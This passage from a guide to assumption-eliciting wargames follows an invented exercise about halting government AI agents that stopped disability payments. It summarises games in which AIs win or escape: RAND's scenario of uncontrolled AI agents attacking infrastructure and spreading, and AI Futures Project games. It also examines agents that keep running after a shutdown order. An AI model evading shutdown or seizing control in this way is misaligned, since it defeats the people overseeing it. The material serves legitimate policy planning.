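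Those who do come may try to change the game. Downes-Martin, a professor at the US Naval War College, watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game during play and seriously damage its results for the serving four-star officer who had sponsored it. He also argues that years of management erode people's specialist skills and that past success makes senior people overconfident. He bases these generalisations on a few popular works and his own experience, so they don't justify excluding anyone, but they support having a working engineer beside a senior official.

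His remedy is to "recruit, not invite" senior players. The organiser meets each candidate while the design is still open, explains the sponsor's aims, adopts any good ideas and asks them to commit to playing the game as designed. Anyone who refuses should not lead a group. An organiser can recruit a named substitute in the same way.

A minister may also have only two hours for a game that needs seven, and a serving official may be unwilling to say on the record that a department has no plan for a shutdown. Organisers can promise not to attribute remarks, or they can invite retired officials, who risk less by speaking candidly but may describe outdated procedures.

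### Mixed groups and single professions

When the aim is to elicit assumptions, the main argument for mixing professions is that people have to explain what others in their own profession would have understood without being told. Engineers who agree to "stop the system" may not need to tell one another whether they mean blocking new tasks, cancelling the agents' access to government accounts or turning off the servers. A lawyer at the same table would have to ask, because an order to do one of these things may not cover the others.

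Mixed groups can also waste time. Batalis and colleagues found that conversations sometimes wandered or stayed abstract when participants didn't know enough about one another's subjects, and they suggest an introductory session or fuller background papers. In a game, that material should explain terms without answering the sponsor's question. If players read in the briefing that the regulator can halt the system, nobody will reveal that they had assumed otherwise.

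Deference is harder to deal with because it can look like agreement. In *Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?*, a study of panels that award research money, one reviewer liked a proposal but deferred to a colleague who kept claiming expertise in the area. The panels largely considered this kind of deference a strength. It often is, since an engineer should usually accept a lawyer's reading of a statute. But the organiser of a halting game wants to record the engineer's mistaken belief about the statute, and can't do so if the engineer defers before stating it.

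Compromise also hides beliefs. Half of a group might want to halt the whole system and half to leave it running, so they agree to halt only the payments software, though none of them thinks that will work. Their agreement is also weak evidence that they have found a good answer. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier studies in which two panels discussed the same submission separately. Discussion brought the members of each panel closer together, but it did not bring the two panels closer to each other and often drove them further apart.

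Groups of one profession make sense when the sponsor wants to compare professions, but then every group should play the same role. If engineers play the company and lawyers play the regulator, nobody can tell whether the company group refused an order because its members were engineers or because they were playing a company. Mixed groups are better for the halting game, where the question is how institutions depend on one another.

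### Status, first speakers and polarisation

*The impact of status and social context on health service co-design* describes a discussion group about British doctors' surgeries in which a lead receptionist began to explain what staff tell patients about getting test results. The practice manager, the most senior person there, interrupted and finished the sentence. The manager may have been right, but the researchers never heard the receptionist's version.

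Experiments support the worry. *The Equalization Phenomenon* (Dubrovsky, Kiesler and Sethna, 1991) found that the high-status member dominated face-to-face discussions and was more often the first to propose a decision, and that people who proposed first had more influence. Stelmakh and colleagues cite another experiment in which the first proposal predicted a group's decision better than the members' combined opinions before the meeting. Experience can also confer status. Cyber and Specialist Operations Command's *Wargaming wisdom* (2024) criticises the cooperative board game Pandemic because experienced players tell the others what to do.

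But first speakers do not always prevail. Stelmakh and colleagues ran a trial at a large machine learning conference in 2020, with 2,797 reviewers and 1,544 papers that had divided their reviewers. They asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion of some papers and the most critical reviewer to open the rest. The favourable openers had initially given their papers an average of 4.03 on a six-point scale, and the critical openers 2.76. The conference accepted 21% of the papers with favourable openers and 25% of those with critical ones. Herding towards the first speaker would have produced a difference in the other direction, and this one was small enough that chance could easily explain it.

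The reviewers all wrote their own assessments first, then held a written discussion without seeing one another's names. We cannot tell from the trial which of these conditions mattered. Writing alone may not be enough to remove status differences. *Computer-Mediated Communication and Social Information* (Weisband, Schneider and Connolly, 1995) reports three experiments in which these differences persisted in electronic groups as well as face-to-face ones.

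Another danger is polarisation, in which a group that leans one way moves further that way after talking. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for it in 21 Deliberative Polls, events at which randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings and discuss policy in small moderated groups. Attitudes ran from 0 to 1. If a group's average was *m*₁ before the discussion and *m*₂ afterwards, its polarisation was

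*P* = *m*₂ − *m*₁ when *m*₁ > 0.5, and *P* = *m*₁ − *m*₂ when *m*₁ < 0.5.

A positive *P* means the group moved towards the extreme it was already nearer. Across 2,601 group-issue pairs, the average *P* was −0.022, a slight move towards the middle, and only 45% of the groups polarised. Groups also did not routinely adopt the views of their male, richer or better-educated members, moving towards those members' starting position in 45% to 49% of cases, depending on the measure.

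These results are reassuring about well-run discussion, but less so about wargames. The gap between a minister and the manager of a local office is wider than most gaps between randomly chosen citizens, and players have to reach a joint decision, which Luskin and colleagues acknowledge may change a discussion's effects. Like-minded groups are also more likely to become extreme without rules. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports an experiment that grouped people by their attitude to a linguistic minority, then randomly assigned them to discussions with or without norms for fair deliberation. Groups without the norms became more extreme, while groups with them could avoid this.

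The easiest remedy is to have all players write down their own answers before anyone speaks. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* recommends that members of review committees think privately and then each present their initial views in full before any discussion. This makes it harder for senior or confident members to dominate, and in a game it also preserves beliefs that would otherwise be lost when the group compromises. People who write first can still change their minds. In the conference trial, the reviewers who opened discussions still moved their scores towards those of their colleagues.

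A facilitator who has no stake in the decision and does not work for anyone in the group can ask junior members to speak first and stop others from finishing their sentences for them. Organisers can also seat the most senior people together. This frees everyone else to speak, but it separates the senior people from those who would correct them, so their group needs at least one specialist who does not depend on them for promotion.

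### Playing one's own job or somebody else's

People who play their own jobs bring their institution's habits with them. If an official from the regulator spends the first twenty minutes asking who will sign the order, that is useful evidence about how the regulator works. But these players may defend their employer, and even sincere ones can be wrong about what they would do in a real crisis. *Wargame players don't know that they don't know* (2019) cites research in which people could not estimate how they would have behaved with different information, even when they had an incentive to get it right. How people play their own jobs is therefore better evidence of what they currently believe than of what their institution will do.

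When players take on somebody else's job, their moves reveal what they believe about that person's institution rather than their own. If Western experts play Chinese officials and refuse to let foreign inspectors into a data centre, they show that they expect Beijing to refuse. That expectation could matter a great deal, since the same experts may be advising their own governments on whether to propose inspections, but it is poor evidence of what Chinese officials would do. Tecott agrees with Lin-Greenberg and colleagues that it is hard to represent an adversary's thinking well enough to draw conclusions from it. If the sponsor wants to know how China is likely to respond, the organiser needs people with direct experience of Chinese government. Otherwise the organiser should report the move as a Western belief about China.

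An organiser with enough players can have a regulator's staff play the regulator in one group and AI company employees play it in another. Any difference between their decisions would suggest where the companies misread the regulator, or where the regulator's staff see themselves too favourably.

### Animal advocates playing governments in Warsaw

A game in Warsaw in September 2025 shows how much the choice of players can affect the findings. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how 19 leaders of the animal movement tested their strategies against rapid AI progress and international conflict. The organisers chose people for their potential influence on the movement's direction and assigned roles based on their expertise. Pairs of players represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, alternative protein makers, advocacy groups, funders and the media. They played four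 rounds in three hours.

The scenario began in January 2029, as China was spreading AI-run chicken farms at home and in parts of Africa. Advocates launched huge campaigns against the farms in several African regions, but the chicken was cheap and plentiful and consumers hardly reacted. An undercover investigation in China failed. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked until American companies developed AGI, which made the strikers replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them. A coalition of animal groups held up better when funding collapsed, and early friendships with AI company employees brought in hundreds of millions of dollars when those employees became rich.

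One participant concluded that the movement's normal strategies had "lost all potency" and had no time to take effect. The advocates may be right to worry, but the format contributed to the result. Each round lasted at most 45 minutes, which suits an executive order better than a campaign that takes years to change public opinion. Another participant said that the animal organisations had come badly unprepared.

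The choice of players is a bigger reason for caution. Movement leaders played the government that banned cultivated meat in the first round, and the companies and officials who later dismissed the advocates. Their moves show what people in the movement expect from those in power. Sentient Futures acknowledges that the game was only as good as the players' ability to see the world as their characters would, and it does not offer the results as a prediction. Every run ended with the United States and China close to war. This may be due as much to the design as to the players, because the organisers had adapted the game from an exercise based on *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race to build advanced AI. If a few trade officials and meat company executives had played the relevant roles, the advocates could have compared their expectations with how those players acted.

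### A roster for the halting game

The invented halting game mixes people who play their own jobs with a few who play a role at another institution. The organiser makes sure that nobody sits with their own line manager and that every group has a technical specialist and someone from outside the institution it represents. The industry players come from different firms.

| Group | Player | Role in the game | Reason for the placement |
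|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister's office | Former cabinet minister | Prime minister | Has made similar decisions and has no post to protect |
| | Senior official from that office | Own job | Knows whom the office consults before instructing a ministry |
| | Former government press officer | Press secretary | Knows how soon the prime minister must speak publicly |
| | Justice ministry lawyer | Legal adviser | Knows what a prime minister can order |
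| | National security official | Own job | Will ask whether the incident is an attack |
| | University AI engineer | Scientific adviser | Can correct the seniors without risking a career |
| Departments | Director of pension payments | Director of disability benefits | Knows the work but does not manage the next player |
| | Manager of a local benefits office | Own job | Knows whether clerks could pay people by hand |
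| | Head of IT at the tax office | Own job | Controls the agents' access to government accounts |
| | Government contracts manager | Own job | Knows what departments can demand from a supplier |
| | Housing official | Own job | Would lose a working service in a complete halt |
| | Sales manager at an AI supplier | Head of digital services | Shows what suppliers assume about their customers |
| Company | AI company executive | Chief executive | Knows what a company risks by obeying or refusing |
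| | Engineer who operates AI agents | Own job | Knows what stopping them involves |
| | AI safety engineer | Own job | Would investigate the fault and might want a longer halt |
| | Technology company lawyer | Own job | Reads the contract from the supplier's side |
| | Official from the AI regulator | Head of government relations | Shows what regulators assume about companies |
| | Civil servant who buys software | Customer manager | Shows what customers expect a supplier to do |
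| Regulator | Former deputy head of the AI regulator | Head of the regulator | Knows which powers the regulator uses in practice |
| | Data protection lawyer | Enforcement lawyer | Knows how companies challenge orders in court |
| | Technical inspector | Own job | Knows what inspectors can see inside a supplier's system |
| | Aviation safety official | Head of incident response | Has grounded aircraft and may ask why AI is different |
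| | Disability rights campaigner | Public liaison officer | Knows what a missed payment does to a household |
| | Engineer at an AI company | Technical adviser | Shows what companies assume about a regulator's skills |

The roster has six technical specialists: the university engineer, the head of IT, the two engineers in the company group, the inspector and the regulator's technical adviser. If the organiser assigned all 24 players to the four groups at random, each group would have a 14% chance of getting no specialist, and there would be a 51% chance that at least one group got none. A group without a specialist could spend a whole move planning to use an off switch that does not exist.

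Putting officials in the company group makes its decisions a little less typical of a company, which is why industry players outnumber them there four to two. Before the groups meet, all 24 players write down who they think has the authority to halt the system and who would carry out the order. If the regulator's official and the AI executive give different answers, the organiser will have a record of both, even if the company group later gives a single answer.

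## Writing the scenario and the inductive and deductive moves

A scenario is the situation players find when the game begins, together with whatever the designer has decided about the world around it. Players can't reveal their beliefs about anything the designer has settled in advance, so it makes sense to choose which assumptions to examine before writing the story.

### Starting from the assumptions

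Around 1990, researchers at RAND developed a procedure called assumption-based planning to help the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Planners list the assumptions about the future that an existing plan depends on, work out which could fail, and prepare for those failures. A game designer can borrow the first two steps.

In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) call an assumption important if an organisation would have to change its plans significantly were the assumption false. Some major beliefs fail this test. The US Army's doctrine writers expected to fight alongside other countries' forces, and the Army had spent a great deal preparing for it, but its operations would have stayed the same if it had fought alone. Their expectation that American long-range weapons would be effective passed the test, because the whole concept depended on it. Dewar's 2002 book,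 also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaced "important" with the builder's term "load-bearing".

An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. Without a time limit, almost every assumption would be vulnerable, since almost anything changes eventually. In Dewar's example, a plan for a dinner for two on Friday assumes that the other person will be free. That assumption is much more vulnerable for a first date than for a spouse's birthday.

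Whether an assumption is load-bearing also depends on what the players think is at stake. Let *C* again be the loss from acting, here from halting an AI system, and *L* the loss from the harm that acting might avert. The halt averts the harm with probability *p* if the assumption is true and *q* if it is false. A group that weighs only these losses depends on the assumption when

*p* × *L* > *C* > *q* × *L*,

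because it would order the halt if it believed the assumption and not otherwise. Take the assumption that an off switch exists, with *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.1. If the harm is five times as bad as the halt, the expected benefit is 3*C* with the switch and 0.5*C* without it, so the order depends on the switch. If the harm is a hundred times as bad, the benefit is 60*C* or 10*C*, and the group gives the order either way. Frightened players may not be relying on the off switch at all.

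The hardest assumptions to find are those that nobody wrote down. Dewar and colleagues read the Army's documents, interviewed the people who had drafted them and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, eight of them implicit. They suggest looking at statements that express a choice, such as a decision to stress attack over defence, because planners usually base a choice on some belief about the world. An analyst can learn much less from a promise to train excellent soldiers. Omissions can also reveal assumptions. If a plan relies on a weapon but includes no steps to take when it fails, the planners probably assumed that it would work. Dewar recommends showing outsiders the list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", since a fresh reader may add something that seemed too obvious to include.

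Suppose the government in the invented halting game already has a short emergency procedure. After a serious incident, the regulator orders a halt, the company carries it out within an hour, and departments process cases by hand until the system is safe. The designer could sort the procedure's assumptions as follows.

| Assumption | If it were false | Could it fail by March 2028? | Use in the game |
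|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator's order binds ministries | Somebody else would have to give the order | Yes, its powers may cover only companies | Leave open |
| The agents stop when the company cuts them off | The order would achieve little | Yes, if departments run copies on their own servers | Leave open at first, then declare false |
| Clerks can make payments by hand | A halt would leave two million people without money | Yes, as experienced clerks leave | Leave open, with staff figures ready |
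| The country still has an AI regulator | The procedure would collapse | Very unlikely | Leave out |
| The regulator publishes its findings within a month | Little would change | Yes | Leave out |

Only the first three assumptions are both load-bearing and vulnerable. But they come from the designer's reading of a document. Designers run a game because the officials who would carry out the procedure may rely on quite different beliefs.

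The Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook* uses "assumptions" to mean the stipulations that keep a game on its subject, such as that a neighbouring country stays neutral. Accepting a stipulation doesn't show whether a player believes it. A designer should keep a list of these stipulations so that nobody later reports one as an expert opinion.

### Date, capabilities, actors and number of moves

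A sponsor sometimes prescribes the scenario, and the designer has to build the game around it. The Naval War College calls this a front-end scenario. In a back-end scenario, the designer first decides what the game needs to find out, then chooses the story. Back-end scenarios suit elicitation better. A sponsor who insists on a foreign cyberattack, for example, has already decided who caused the incident, so the game can't elicit the players' views on that.

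A scenario's date determines how much of the players' existing knowledge applies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes games set 12 to 18 months ahead. The organisers tell players to assume that technology and politics are much as they are today, except where the scenario changes them, so officials can draw on what they know about their own institutions. In a game set ten years ahead, the designer would have to invent the laws, the machines and the government, and players would mostly react to those inventions. The halting game is set in March 2028, about fifteen months from now. Some experienced clerks will have left by then, but the statutes will probably be the same.

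A scenario should describe what the AI system can do, because labels mean different things to different players. In a RAND scenario summarised by Rich Girven of RAND, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months, and an American company says that it already has AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what each of them meant by AGI. The scenario should define the term unless the sponsor wants to know how officials understand it. In the halting game, players read that the agents approve payments, answer letters, update case files and pass tasks to one another, and that a person checks about one decision in fifty, but they do not read how to stop the agents.

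The four player groups are the main actors, but the designer also has to decide whether AI systems are actors with aims of their own. In the halting game, the control team decides what the agents do and treats them as faulty software rather than as actors. This rules out a story in which the agents resist being halted. If a player suspects that they are resisting, the control team should record the suspicion as a belief the scenario did not allow for.

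The number of moves depends mostly on the time available. A seven-hour day has 420 minutes. The opening briefing takes 30, the players' individual written answers 15, lunch 45 and the debrief 60, which leaves 270. Three moves of 90 minutes each allow 10 minutes for reading, 40 for deciding, and 40 for the control team to work out and announce the results. With four moves, the control team would have only about 17 minutes per move. The scenario can still cover more than a day, because the designer can jump ahead between moves, a technique the Naval War College calls a move-step.

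### When the premise settles the result

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, runs tabletop games in which people play governments, AI companies and AIs. Two of these games began from nearly opposite premises. In one, the US government was far more worried about AI and far more competent than seems likely, and it led an international agreement to pause AI development. The humans won that game easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent government, and it was equally unwilling to accept American dominance in AI. Everyone else played their roles roughly as they expected the real actors to behave, and the AIs won easily.

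A participant in both games attributed the difference mainly to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and influence. If talks failed, it could accept some risk of an AI takeover and expect to win the race, so China had reason to take almost any American offer that gave it a share of the benefits. When China made a counterproposal in the first game, even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support it against the United States. In the second game, China had nothing to offer a leading United States that did not care about the risk. That game also started about nine months before superintelligence arrived, which left China little time to negotiate.

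The premise of the first game supplied the hardest part of a pause, a powerful government that wanted one and knew how to organise it. The game could therefore at most suggest how others would respond to such a government, not whether a pause would work. The second result similarly depends on the starting date and on how the designers divided up the world's computing power.

The premise may not be the only reason the two games ended differently. The AI player drew the AIs' goals from a range that included good, bad and mixed ones, so the AIs may have had different goals in each game. One person involved also thought China could have won by pressing for a deal earlier. Still, the premise plausibly explains most of the contrast, and it would be rash to quote either result without stating the premise.

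War on the Rocks advises asking after a game how its simplifications affected the main results. A designer can do part of this beforehand by giving the scenario to a few colleagues who will not play and asking each to predict the ending. If they all predict the same one, the scenario probably leaves the players too little to decide. The designer can then change one sentence at a time and ask again. If changing a single sentence changes everyone's prediction, either the game should be about what that sentence says or the final report should print the sentence next to the result.

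### How the two kinds of move work

A designer can build a move around induction, which is reasoning from particular facts to a general account, or deduction, which is working out what follows from a general claim.

In an inductive move, players receive a situation with no stated cause or outcome. The control team asks an open question, such as what is going on, what the group will do about it, and why it expects that to work. The group has to construct its own explanation, which it hands in with its decision and any questions it wanted answered. The most common problem is a vague answer. A group under time pressure may write that it will "convene a crisis meeting and coordinate with stakeholders", which is too general for any official to dispute. The control team can ask who instructs whom, by what time, and what the other party is expected to do. It should not ask which body orders the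 halt, because that question presupposes that somebody does.

A deductive move starts from a stated outcome or hypothesis. Players might read that a halt order has gone out but the AI agents are still running. The control team asks what this implies, what must have happened to bring it about, or whether it could happen at all. The group hands in a chain of consequences, a list of conditions or a reasoned objection. The danger is that players accept the designer's premise out of politeness and reason fluently from it without believing it. An analyst may then report that experts expect agents to keep running after a halt order, when only the designer expected it. To prevent this, every player can write down, before the discussion, how likely the premise is and what would make it impossible.

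A deductive move is useful because people quickly dismiss uncomfortable possibilities. Dewar illustrates this with a group of American officers in 1940. One suggests that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii from the air, and the others reject the idea without considering it. In the last step of assumption-based planning, Dewar and colleagues treat a merely plausible failure as certain, build a fictitious world around it and plan again from there. Players in a deductive move do much the same, and can still say at the end that they find the premise absurd.

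Other authors use "inductive" and "deductive" differently. The Naval War College applies the words to whole games. It runs inductive games early in an idea's development, when players explore and analysts look for patterns afterwards, and deductive games later, to support or refute an existing hypothesis. Brightman and Dewey use the words to describe how players think.

No published game about AI seems to label its moves as inductive and deductive, but RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario comes close to the pattern. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. Players have to form their own view, and their preferred responses depended heavily on whom they blamed. In the second turn, a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around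 the world, so they now have to reason from a stated cause. The first turn is not fully open, however, because the players discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared.

### How much information to give

Players in an inductive move nearly always ask for more information. In 2008 the Naval War College tested a game design called Final Destination 2, partly to see what happens when players get it. Brightman and Dewey describe two groups that worked through the same six homeland security episodes, each building on the last. The organisers had matched the groups on age, race, gender, education, occupation, years of experience and personality type. One group received all the data it asked for while the other received only limited answers, and neither group knew about the difference.

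The fully informed group concentrated on tactical detail, reasoned deductively, and kept its hypotheses even when they were unproductive. The group with less information took a broader view and was better at connecting threats that looked unrelated, which Brightman and Dewey describe as inductive thinking. Its members also reported more cohesion, meaning a sense of working together towards a common goal. This difference appeared right after the first move and lasted for the rest of the game.

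Brightman and Dewey write that the test "did not prove" a link between information, cohesion and success against such threats. They argue that wargames are not experiments, and that even repeated games lack the controls needed to generalise from them. The result could also be due to chance. Two groups of people will always differ somewhat, so even if information had no effect, there would be an even chance that the less informed group was the more cohesive one. The same result in five independent pairs of groups would be much more persuasive, since chance alone would produce it only about 3% of the time.

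The test does suggest that, to elicit assumptions, the control team should answer only the questions that a real official could get answered in the time available. The argument for this rule is stronger than the evidence from two groups. Players who cannot get a fact have to fill the gap with what they believe, and the designer wants to learn those beliefs. The control team should also write down the questions it does not answer, because a question such as whether the agents have a backup server shows what the group thinks matters. Cohesion is a more doubtful benefit here, because players who feel united may not bother to spell out what they all take for granted.

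### The Day After procedure and Tsunami

The Robot Insurgency games descend from an older RAND procedure called The Day After, in which players go through a future crisis and then return to the present. RAND used it in the early 1990s to study nuclear proliferation. *The Day After... Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) summarises exercises that raised questions for the US Air Force, such as how to project power against a nuclear-armed regional enemy.

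The Day After procedure has three steps. In the first, players face a crisis some years ahead and decide what to advise. In the second, the crisis has moved on and they advise again. In the third, they return to the present day and discuss how the government could better prepare for the crisis. This last step distinguishes the procedure from an ordinary crisis exercise. In the first two steps, players show what they think institutions can do at short notice, and in the third they show what they think institutions could change in a few years.

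Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, used the procedure to study attacks on computer networks. Senior national security officials and representatives of the telecommunications and information industries responded to a hypothetical conflict, set around 2000, between Iran and the United States and its allies over a threat to Saudi Arabia. Six groups played the exercise between January and June 1995. The organisers repeated it to identify the main schools of thought among policymakers, which a single run cannot do. But they kept revising the exercise as they went, so the six groups answered slightly different questions.

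RAND's current AGI series uses a shortened version. Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to roughly 13 players in each two-hour run. The players need no preparation. At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first responses, but according to Smith and colleagues, only some groups discuss what could have been done before the crisis. Skipping that discussion saves time but can miss ideas and concerns that it would have brought out. In two of the Robot Insurgency runs that included it, players discussed fitting shutdown switches to networked machines and raised concerns about security and civil rights, which are easy to overlook during the attack.

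After two hours in a vivid crisis, players who work back from it will naturally recommend preparing for it, even though playing it has not made it any more likely. A designer can ask them which preparations would still be worthwhile if the crisis never came. Some versions also push players towards agreement, which can hide what each expert assumes. For a 2016 project on air operations in the Pacific, for example, RAND described an exercise for 12 to 24 experts that used "retrospective futurology" to reach a consensus.

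All the players in the Robot Insurgency games advise the same president. They can argue about how China would react, but nobody plays China. In Tsunami, another RAND game, the players represent different states. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents it as a way to explore how AGI might change relations between countries whose leaders are trying to absorb the technology while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. Researchers can use a game like this to compare what one government expects of another with what the other side's players do. The Day After is better suited to finding out what one government thinks it needs to prepare.

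The halting game borrows from both. Its four groups, like states, have conflicting interests and can surprise one another, and its debrief ends by returning to the present.

### Which move should come first

An inductive move should normally come first, because players cannot forget a premise once they have read it. If they have already read that the agents kept running after a halt, they are unlikely to reveal that they had thought halting was easy. War on the Rocks describes a first game as a source of hypotheses for later stages of research to evaluate. The same order works within a single day. The groups' explanations in the first move show which beliefs they are relying on, and a later deductive move can introduce a premise that contradicts one of them.

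This order has exceptions. A sponsor with a finished plan and two hours of a minister's time may do better to go straight to the plan's weakest assumption. Players who know very little about a technology may need a stated outcome before they can say anything useful. An organiser with enough runs can reverse the order in half of them to find out how much the premise changes what people write in the open move.

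The designer also has to decide when to write the deductive premise. If the control team writes it over lunch, they can target a belief that the groups have just expressed, but the premise will differ from run to run and the answers will be hard to compare. A fixed premise permits comparison but may contradict a belief that nobody in the room holds. For a single run of the halting game, the designer could prepare three premises, one against each load-bearing, vulnerable assumption in the emergency procedure, and let the control team choose the one that targets the assumption the groups relied on most. For a series of runs, using the same premise throughout would be better.

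### Both moves for the halting game

In the first move of the invented game, which is inductive, all four groups read the same text:

> It is 9 a.m. on Tuesday 14 March 2028. Over the weekend, the AI agents the government uses in twelve departments stopped disability payments to 60,000 people. Nobody can explain why. The agents are still running and are due to pay two million other people on Thursday. A newspaper has the story and will publish it at noon.

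Each group also receives one fact that it alone would know. The company group learns that its engineers have found no fault in the software, and the departments group that callers to the benefits offices are waiting three hours. The regulator group has a letter from a disability charity, and the prime minister's group has a list of the newspaper's questions. The control team then asks:

> What happens between now and midnight? Write down what your group does, whom it informs or instructs, what you expect them to do, and why.

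Neither text contains the word "halt". The players have already written down who they think may halt the system, but nothing in the move indicates that anyone should. Suppose the regulator group writes, "We order the company to stop the agents by ten, and it does." The group has assumed that its order is binding, that the company will obey and that the company can stop the agents. If the group writes only "we intervene", the control team sends the sheet back and asks what the company will receive and from whom.

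The second move continues from the control team's rulings on the first. It is a good place to introduce a wildcard, which is an unlikely, high-impact event that tests an assumption.

The third move is deductive. If the groups have relied mainly on the company's ability to stop the agents, they read this:

> It is Friday 24 March. A few days ago, someone with the authority to do so ordered a complete halt. The company cut off the agents within an hour. This morning, auditors discovered that agents in three departments have been approving payments ever since.

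The text does not name the person who gave the order, so it can follow almost anything that happened earlier in the day. Before anyone speaks, each player writes down the chance that this could really happen, from 0 to 100%, and what would prevent it. The groups then spend forty minutes on two questions:

> What must have been true for this to happen? What do you do today?

An engineer might put the chance at 80%, because departments often keep their own copies of software and their own access keys. A press secretary in the prime minister's group might put it at 5%, because the company has switched the system off. The two players mean different things by "off", and they may have seemed to agree all morning without noticing the difference. A third player might reject the premise because the tax office's access keys expire every night. The control team should record that objection without arguing,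 since it may be correct and somebody can check it the next day.

In the last twenty minutes of the debrief, the players return to the present. Each names one action needed before March 2028 to make a halt work and says who would take it. If the regulator's staff name the company and the company's staff name the departments for the same task, the sponsor learns that each group expects someone else to do it.

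## How the control team uses wildcards and rules on moves

After the first move of the halting game, the control team is the players' only source of information. It has about forty minutes to decide what the four groups' plans led to and write up the results. It also keeps time, answers questions and plays every actor that no group represents.

In ShakeOut's exercise plan for earthquake drills, controllers set the pace and give players information, while simulators play absent people and organisations, such as reporters or relatives. Weuve, Perla and colleagues note in *Wargame Pathologies* (2004) that in military games the control team usually plays the neutral countries and sometimes the enemy. The halting game's absent parties include the newspaper, the courts, the clerks' union and the disability charity. Even these small parts influence the players. For example, a controller who writes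 a furious headline for the newspaper puts pressure on the prime minister's group.

### Scheduled injects, responses and wildcards

A scheduled inject, like the newspaper story at noon, arrives at a fixed time whatever the players do. A response depends on what the players did or asked. If the departments group asks how many clerks can still make payments by hand, the control team replies that there are 300. A wildcard can also arrive at a fixed time, but it is meant to break an assumption.

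Analysts need to know which kind of inject came before a change of plan. A group that changes its plan after asking about the clerks already had doubts about them, while one that does so after a wildcard may never have thought about the clerks before it.

### Borrowing from the foresight literature

The word "wildcard" comes from card games. Creavis' *To Think Impossible Things* traces an early definition to a joint book by three research institutes in France, Denmark and the United States. That book defined a wildcard as an event of relatively low probability but high likely impact on business. John Petersen's book *Out of the Blue* later provided the first full method.

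Some people use "wildcard" more loosely. In the Journal of Futures Studies, Elina Hiltunen (2006) examined published examples and found that many were really gradual changes that people had failed to notice. A game designer should distinguish between the two. The departure of experienced clerks over several years belongs in the scenario, but an accident that stops all of them working on one morning could be a wildcard.

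Bengston (2023), in *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning*, sorts wildcards by how easily people could detect them in advance. Some are in plain sight, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which public health experts had long expected without knowing the date. Others are on the horizon, with a few faint signals buried in noise, as before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The rest are over the horizon, and nobody could foresee them. Designers can't write wildcards of this last kind, because an event that somebody has thought of is no longer wholly unknown. Hauptman and Steinmüller suggest using invented "proxies" instead.

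Wildcards in plain sight are probably the most useful for eliciting assumptions, because one profession in the room may expect the event while the others have never considered it. Bengston describes Oliver Markley's method of finding events that experts consider likely but other important people find hard to believe. The designer of the halting game could ask a benefits manager, an engineer and a lawyer, none of whom will play, what they expect to go wrong that a minister would dismiss. For less foreseeable events, imagination may work better than expertise. The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future collected 132 short stories through a public writing competition about surprising futures.

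Players may object that a wildcard event would never happen. According to Bengston, the future general Matthew Ridgway wrote a wargame in 1940 about a surprise attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, and fellow officers refused to play it because they thought the attack too improbable. The control team can reply that at least one of many unlikely events may well happen. If a government faces 50 independent events, each with a 1% chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The control team can also tell players that the wildcard is a test of their plan, not a forecast.

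### Designing a wildcard

The designer first writes the assumption as a sentence that an event could make false, such as "clerks can make urgent payments by hand". "Departments will cope" is too vague.

The event should break that assumption and as little else as possible. A national power cut would stop the clerks, but it would also stop the agents, close the offices and draw news coverage away from the missing payments. Nobody could tell which effect the players were reacting to.

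The control team can disrupt a group's plan only after the group has committed to it, and the group then needs enough time to respond. In the halting game, the best time for a disruption is the start of the second move, when every group has handed in its first plan and has forty minutes to make another.

Finally, the designer writes down what the players would do if they held the assumption and what they would do if they didn't. Emergency planners do something similar. Massachusetts's *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form* has boxes for the expected action and the expected outcome. A game that elicits assumptions needs two expected actions for each wildcard, and the wildcard is useful only if the two actions differ.

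Let *a* be the probability that a group which held the assumption changes its plan after the wildcard, and *b* the probability that a group which didn't hold it changes its plan anyway. If a group does change its plan, then

odds that it held the assumption = earlier odds × *a*/*b*.

Suppose the odds start even, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2. A change of plan then raises the odds to four to one, an 80% probability. With the power cut, *a* and *b* might both be 0.9, because nearly everyone would change their plans, and the odds would stay even. The designer can only guess at these numbers, so the calculation is more useful for rejecting a poor wildcard than for drawing conclusions from a good one.

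The halting game has one wildcard for each of the three assumptions its designer found in the emergency procedure. The chosen wildcard arrives at 8 a.m. on Wednesday 15 March.

| Assumption | Wildcard | Players who held the assumption | Players who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator's order binds ministries | The highest court, ruling on an unrelated dispute, finds that no regulator can give orders to a ministry | Look for somebody else to give the order, or give up the halt | Carry on, because they already have a minister's instruction |
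| The agents stop when the company cuts them off | Fire destroys the company's control centre. The agents keep running at another site, and the company cannot reach them until Saturday | Wait for the company to regain control | Have each department cancel the agents' access to its accounts |
| Clerks can make payments by hand | A burst water main floods the only building from which clerks can send payments to the banks. It will stay shut for ten days | Delay the halt so that the agents can pay people | Carry on, because they have arranged emergency cash through post offices |

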